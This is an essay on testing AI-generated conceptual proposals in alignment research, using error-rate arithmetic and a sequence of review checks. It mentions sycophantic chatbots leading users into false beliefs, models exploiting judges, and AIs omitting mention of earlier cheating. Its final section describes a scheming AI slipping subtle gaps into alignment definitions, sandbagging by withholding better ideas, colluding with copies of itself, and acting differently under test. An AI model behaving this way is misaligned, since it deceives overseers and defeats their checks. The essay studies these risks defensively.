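Careful reasoning may not be enough to protect against a sycophantic AI. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A sycophantic chatbot can still make this user very confident in a false belief. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts makes this less likely but does not prevent it, presumably because it can still choose which facts to mention.

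An alignment researcher who discusses a new concept with a chatbot faces the same risk, without some of the usual corrections. Trying to build a faster-than-light engine would show that the design doesn't work, but there is no comparable test for a new definition of agency.

### What a 10% error rate does

Screening many proposals is harder than it looks if few of them are good. The figures in this example are hypothetical. An AI proposes 1,000 reframings, of which 2% are good, and reviewers accept 80% of the good ones:

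| | Reviewers accept 10% of bad proposals | Reviewers accept 1% of bad proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Bad proposals accepted | 98 of 980 | about 10 of 980 |
| Share of accepted proposals that are good | 14% | 62% |

Reviewers who are right about 90% of the time would therefore fill the field with bad concepts. Accepting only 1% of bad proposals would help a lot, but reviewers who achieve this by being harsher about everything would also reject more good ones. If they accept only 40% of the good proposals, they lose 12 of the 20, and the share of accepted proposals that are good falls from 62% to 45%.

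*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides measured rates to compare with these. An open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the AI-written critiques that an expert considered nearly worthless, but to only 10% of equally bad ones written by people. If reviewers accepted 29% of bad reframings, only about 5% of the reframings they accepted would be good. The 29% rate may be too pessimistic, since the dataset's creators deliberately included some AI-written critiques that other models overrated.

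After training on a few hundred expert ratings, the model gave none of the 58 worthless AI-written critiques such a high score. That is a large improvement, but a judge with a true error rate of 5% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 58 critiques. At that error rate, only a quarter of the accepted reframings in the example would be good. The researchers also expect that a model trained to score well with such a judge would find many ways to exploit its weaknesses.

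### A procedure for testing proposals

Several imperfect checks can do better than one overall verdict if they fail in different ways. For example, suppose an AI proposes that an outcome is a system's goal to the extent that the system finds another route to it when something blocks the usual one.

Reviewers should begin with many proposals. If each has an independent 2% chance of being good, 100 proposals have an 87% chance of including at least one good one. In practice a model's proposals resemble one another, so it helps to use different models and to ask for ideas from different fields. The old concept should stay among the candidates, since models did worse on problems that GPT-4o had rewritten on its own judgement. Generating more proposals does not help reviewers recognise a good one.

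Next, reviewers can test the proposal by restating perhaps twenty things that researchers already say about goals in the new terms. "The chess program is trying to win" becomes "if you block one line of attack, it finds another", which seems reasonable. "The robot failed to reach its goal" still makes sense too. Under the vacuous definition, the robot could never fail, because whatever it did would count as the best outcome. This test therefore catches definitions that make a word meaningless or describe something other than the original concept.

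Checking a reframing against old statements can also lead people to reject good proposals. Einstein and Grossmann rejected a nearly correct equation because they had mistranslated Newton's law. Some old statements may also need to be abandoned, as physicists abandoned the idea that all observers agree on whether distant events are simultaneous when they accepted relativity. Reviewers should therefore record which statement failed and why, so that someone can reconsider the proposal later.

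Philosophers use known hard cases to test whether a definition is too broad or too narrow, as Carlsmith describes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). For example, if knowledge is justified true belief, then someone who glances at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right knows the time, but most people would not call this knowledge. A river is a hard case for the proposed definition of a goal. If a landslide blocks its channel, the water takes another route to the sea, yet few people would say that reaching the sea is its goal. The AI could amend the definition, or reviewers could decide that rivers have goals to a small extent. Carlsmith notes that philosophers give such intuitions substantial but limited weight.

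An AI has read about the famous cases and can tailor a definition to fit them, so reviewers should keep some newly written cases secret. Some unusual cases may also have no correct answer. Carlsmith thinks the right way to extend a concept may depend on habits of thought peculiar to humans, or may even differ between humans. If so, a definition can fit every familiar case and still extend to new ones in a way that people would not endorse.

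Reviewers should also ask for a prediction that the old concept did not make. If having a goal means finding another route when blocked, then models that more often work around a broken tool will probably also more often work around an instruction to stop. An experiment could refute this, so part of the proposal becomes what Carlsmith calls normal science. The vacuous definition would fail this check because it predicts nothing. But a successful prediction would show only that working around obstacles is a consistent trait, not that it is what people mean by having a goal. The check can also reject good ideas, such as Minkowski's spacetime, which made no new predictions but which Einstein later needed for general relativity.

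Finally, outside critics, such as people from other fields and models from other developers, can look for assumptions that the AI and its users share. It would be better to show them the definition and the test results without the AI's defence of the definition. Redwood Research reports that AIs often fail to mention cheating in earlier work on a project, probably in part because misleading write-ups have convinced them.

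Discussion among critics also helps. Cooper and colleagues found that when four to six experts rated the same critiques independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours, the experts resolved most of their large disagreements. Many of these disagreements had come from reading the text differently.

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that could make such criticism easier to organise. It records each argument's premises, how they are supposed to support the conclusion, the objections to it and rival readings of its sources. It also uses Lean to check formalised arguments. Pensatura helps a critic find the premise to attack, but does not show whether that premise is true.

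Critics may also dismiss an idea because it is unfamiliar, as the physicists at Pocono did with Feynman's diagrams. Good critics are also scarce. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have flooded some philosophy journals and that AI has written some of the referee reports. If a critic hands the review to the model that made the proposal, the proposal no longer gets outside criticism.

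We can estimate how often reviewers miss mistakes by planting some in the work they review. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in conceptual work and seeing whether people catch them with AI help. If reviewers reject all of 100 flawed definitions, they would probably accept fewer than 3% of definitions with similar flaws.

Suppose that each of the four checks passes 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, and that their errors are independent. Of the 1,000 proposals, about 13 good and 8 bad ones would pass all four. So 62% of the accepted proposals would again be good, although each check on its own is much worse than the strict reviewers.

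The main weakness is that the checks may not be independent, since a well-written but empty definition might persuade both the people who translate it and the critics. If one bad proposal in 20 is persuasive enough to pass every check, only 19% of the accepted proposals will be good. The secret cases and the experiment are therefore more valuable, because good writing affects their results less.

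About 7 of the 20 good proposals would fail at least one check, but 6 of these would fail only one. If reviewers run every check on every proposal, they will find about 80 that failed just one, and can give those a second look. This takes more work than stopping at the first failure, but it is a much better way to recover rejected good proposals than searching through all the rejects.

How much testing a reframing needs depends on what people will do with it. A reframing that only suggests an experiment does little harm if it is wrong. Carlsmith is more worried about concepts such as manipulation, because people will need advanced AIs to apply them correctly even in situations that people cannot understand.

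### If the proposing system is misaligned

The AI mistakes discussed so far are honest or come from wanting approval. Carlsmith also considers AIs that scheme, meaning they deliberately undermine people's efforts in order to gain power. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were doing this. If a model did scheme, a false acceptance rate measured on ordinary mistakes would no longer apply, because the model would look for flaws that its reviewers miss.

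Alignment concepts would be an attractive target for a scheming AI because people use them to judge AI systems. Suppose such an AI defines deception as stating something one believes to be false. This definition covers ordinary lies and yields a usable test, but a system that misled its overseers with selected true statements would pass. Reviewers would probably notice a gap this obvious, but a more capable AI could leave a subtler one.

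Each check would need to change if the AI might be scheming. Asking for many proposals gives a scheming AI more chances to mislead reviewers, and every explained rejection teaches it what they look for. Reviewers would have to reveal less about their reasons and write new secret test cases for each round. Copies of the same model could not serve as critics, since they might cooperate with it. Even a successful prediction would be weaker evidence if the AI had helped to run the experiment, or if it was one of the systems tested and could behave differently when it recognised the test.

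A scheming AI could also withhold its good ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. The checks apply only to what the AI proposes, so they would not reveal that it had withheld a better definition. Carlsmith thinks getting alignment research from a scheming AI is very dangerous and should be at most a temporary measure for learning how to rule out scheming. He is more optimistic about getting experimental work from such an AI than conceptual work, because people could check the experiments without trusting it.
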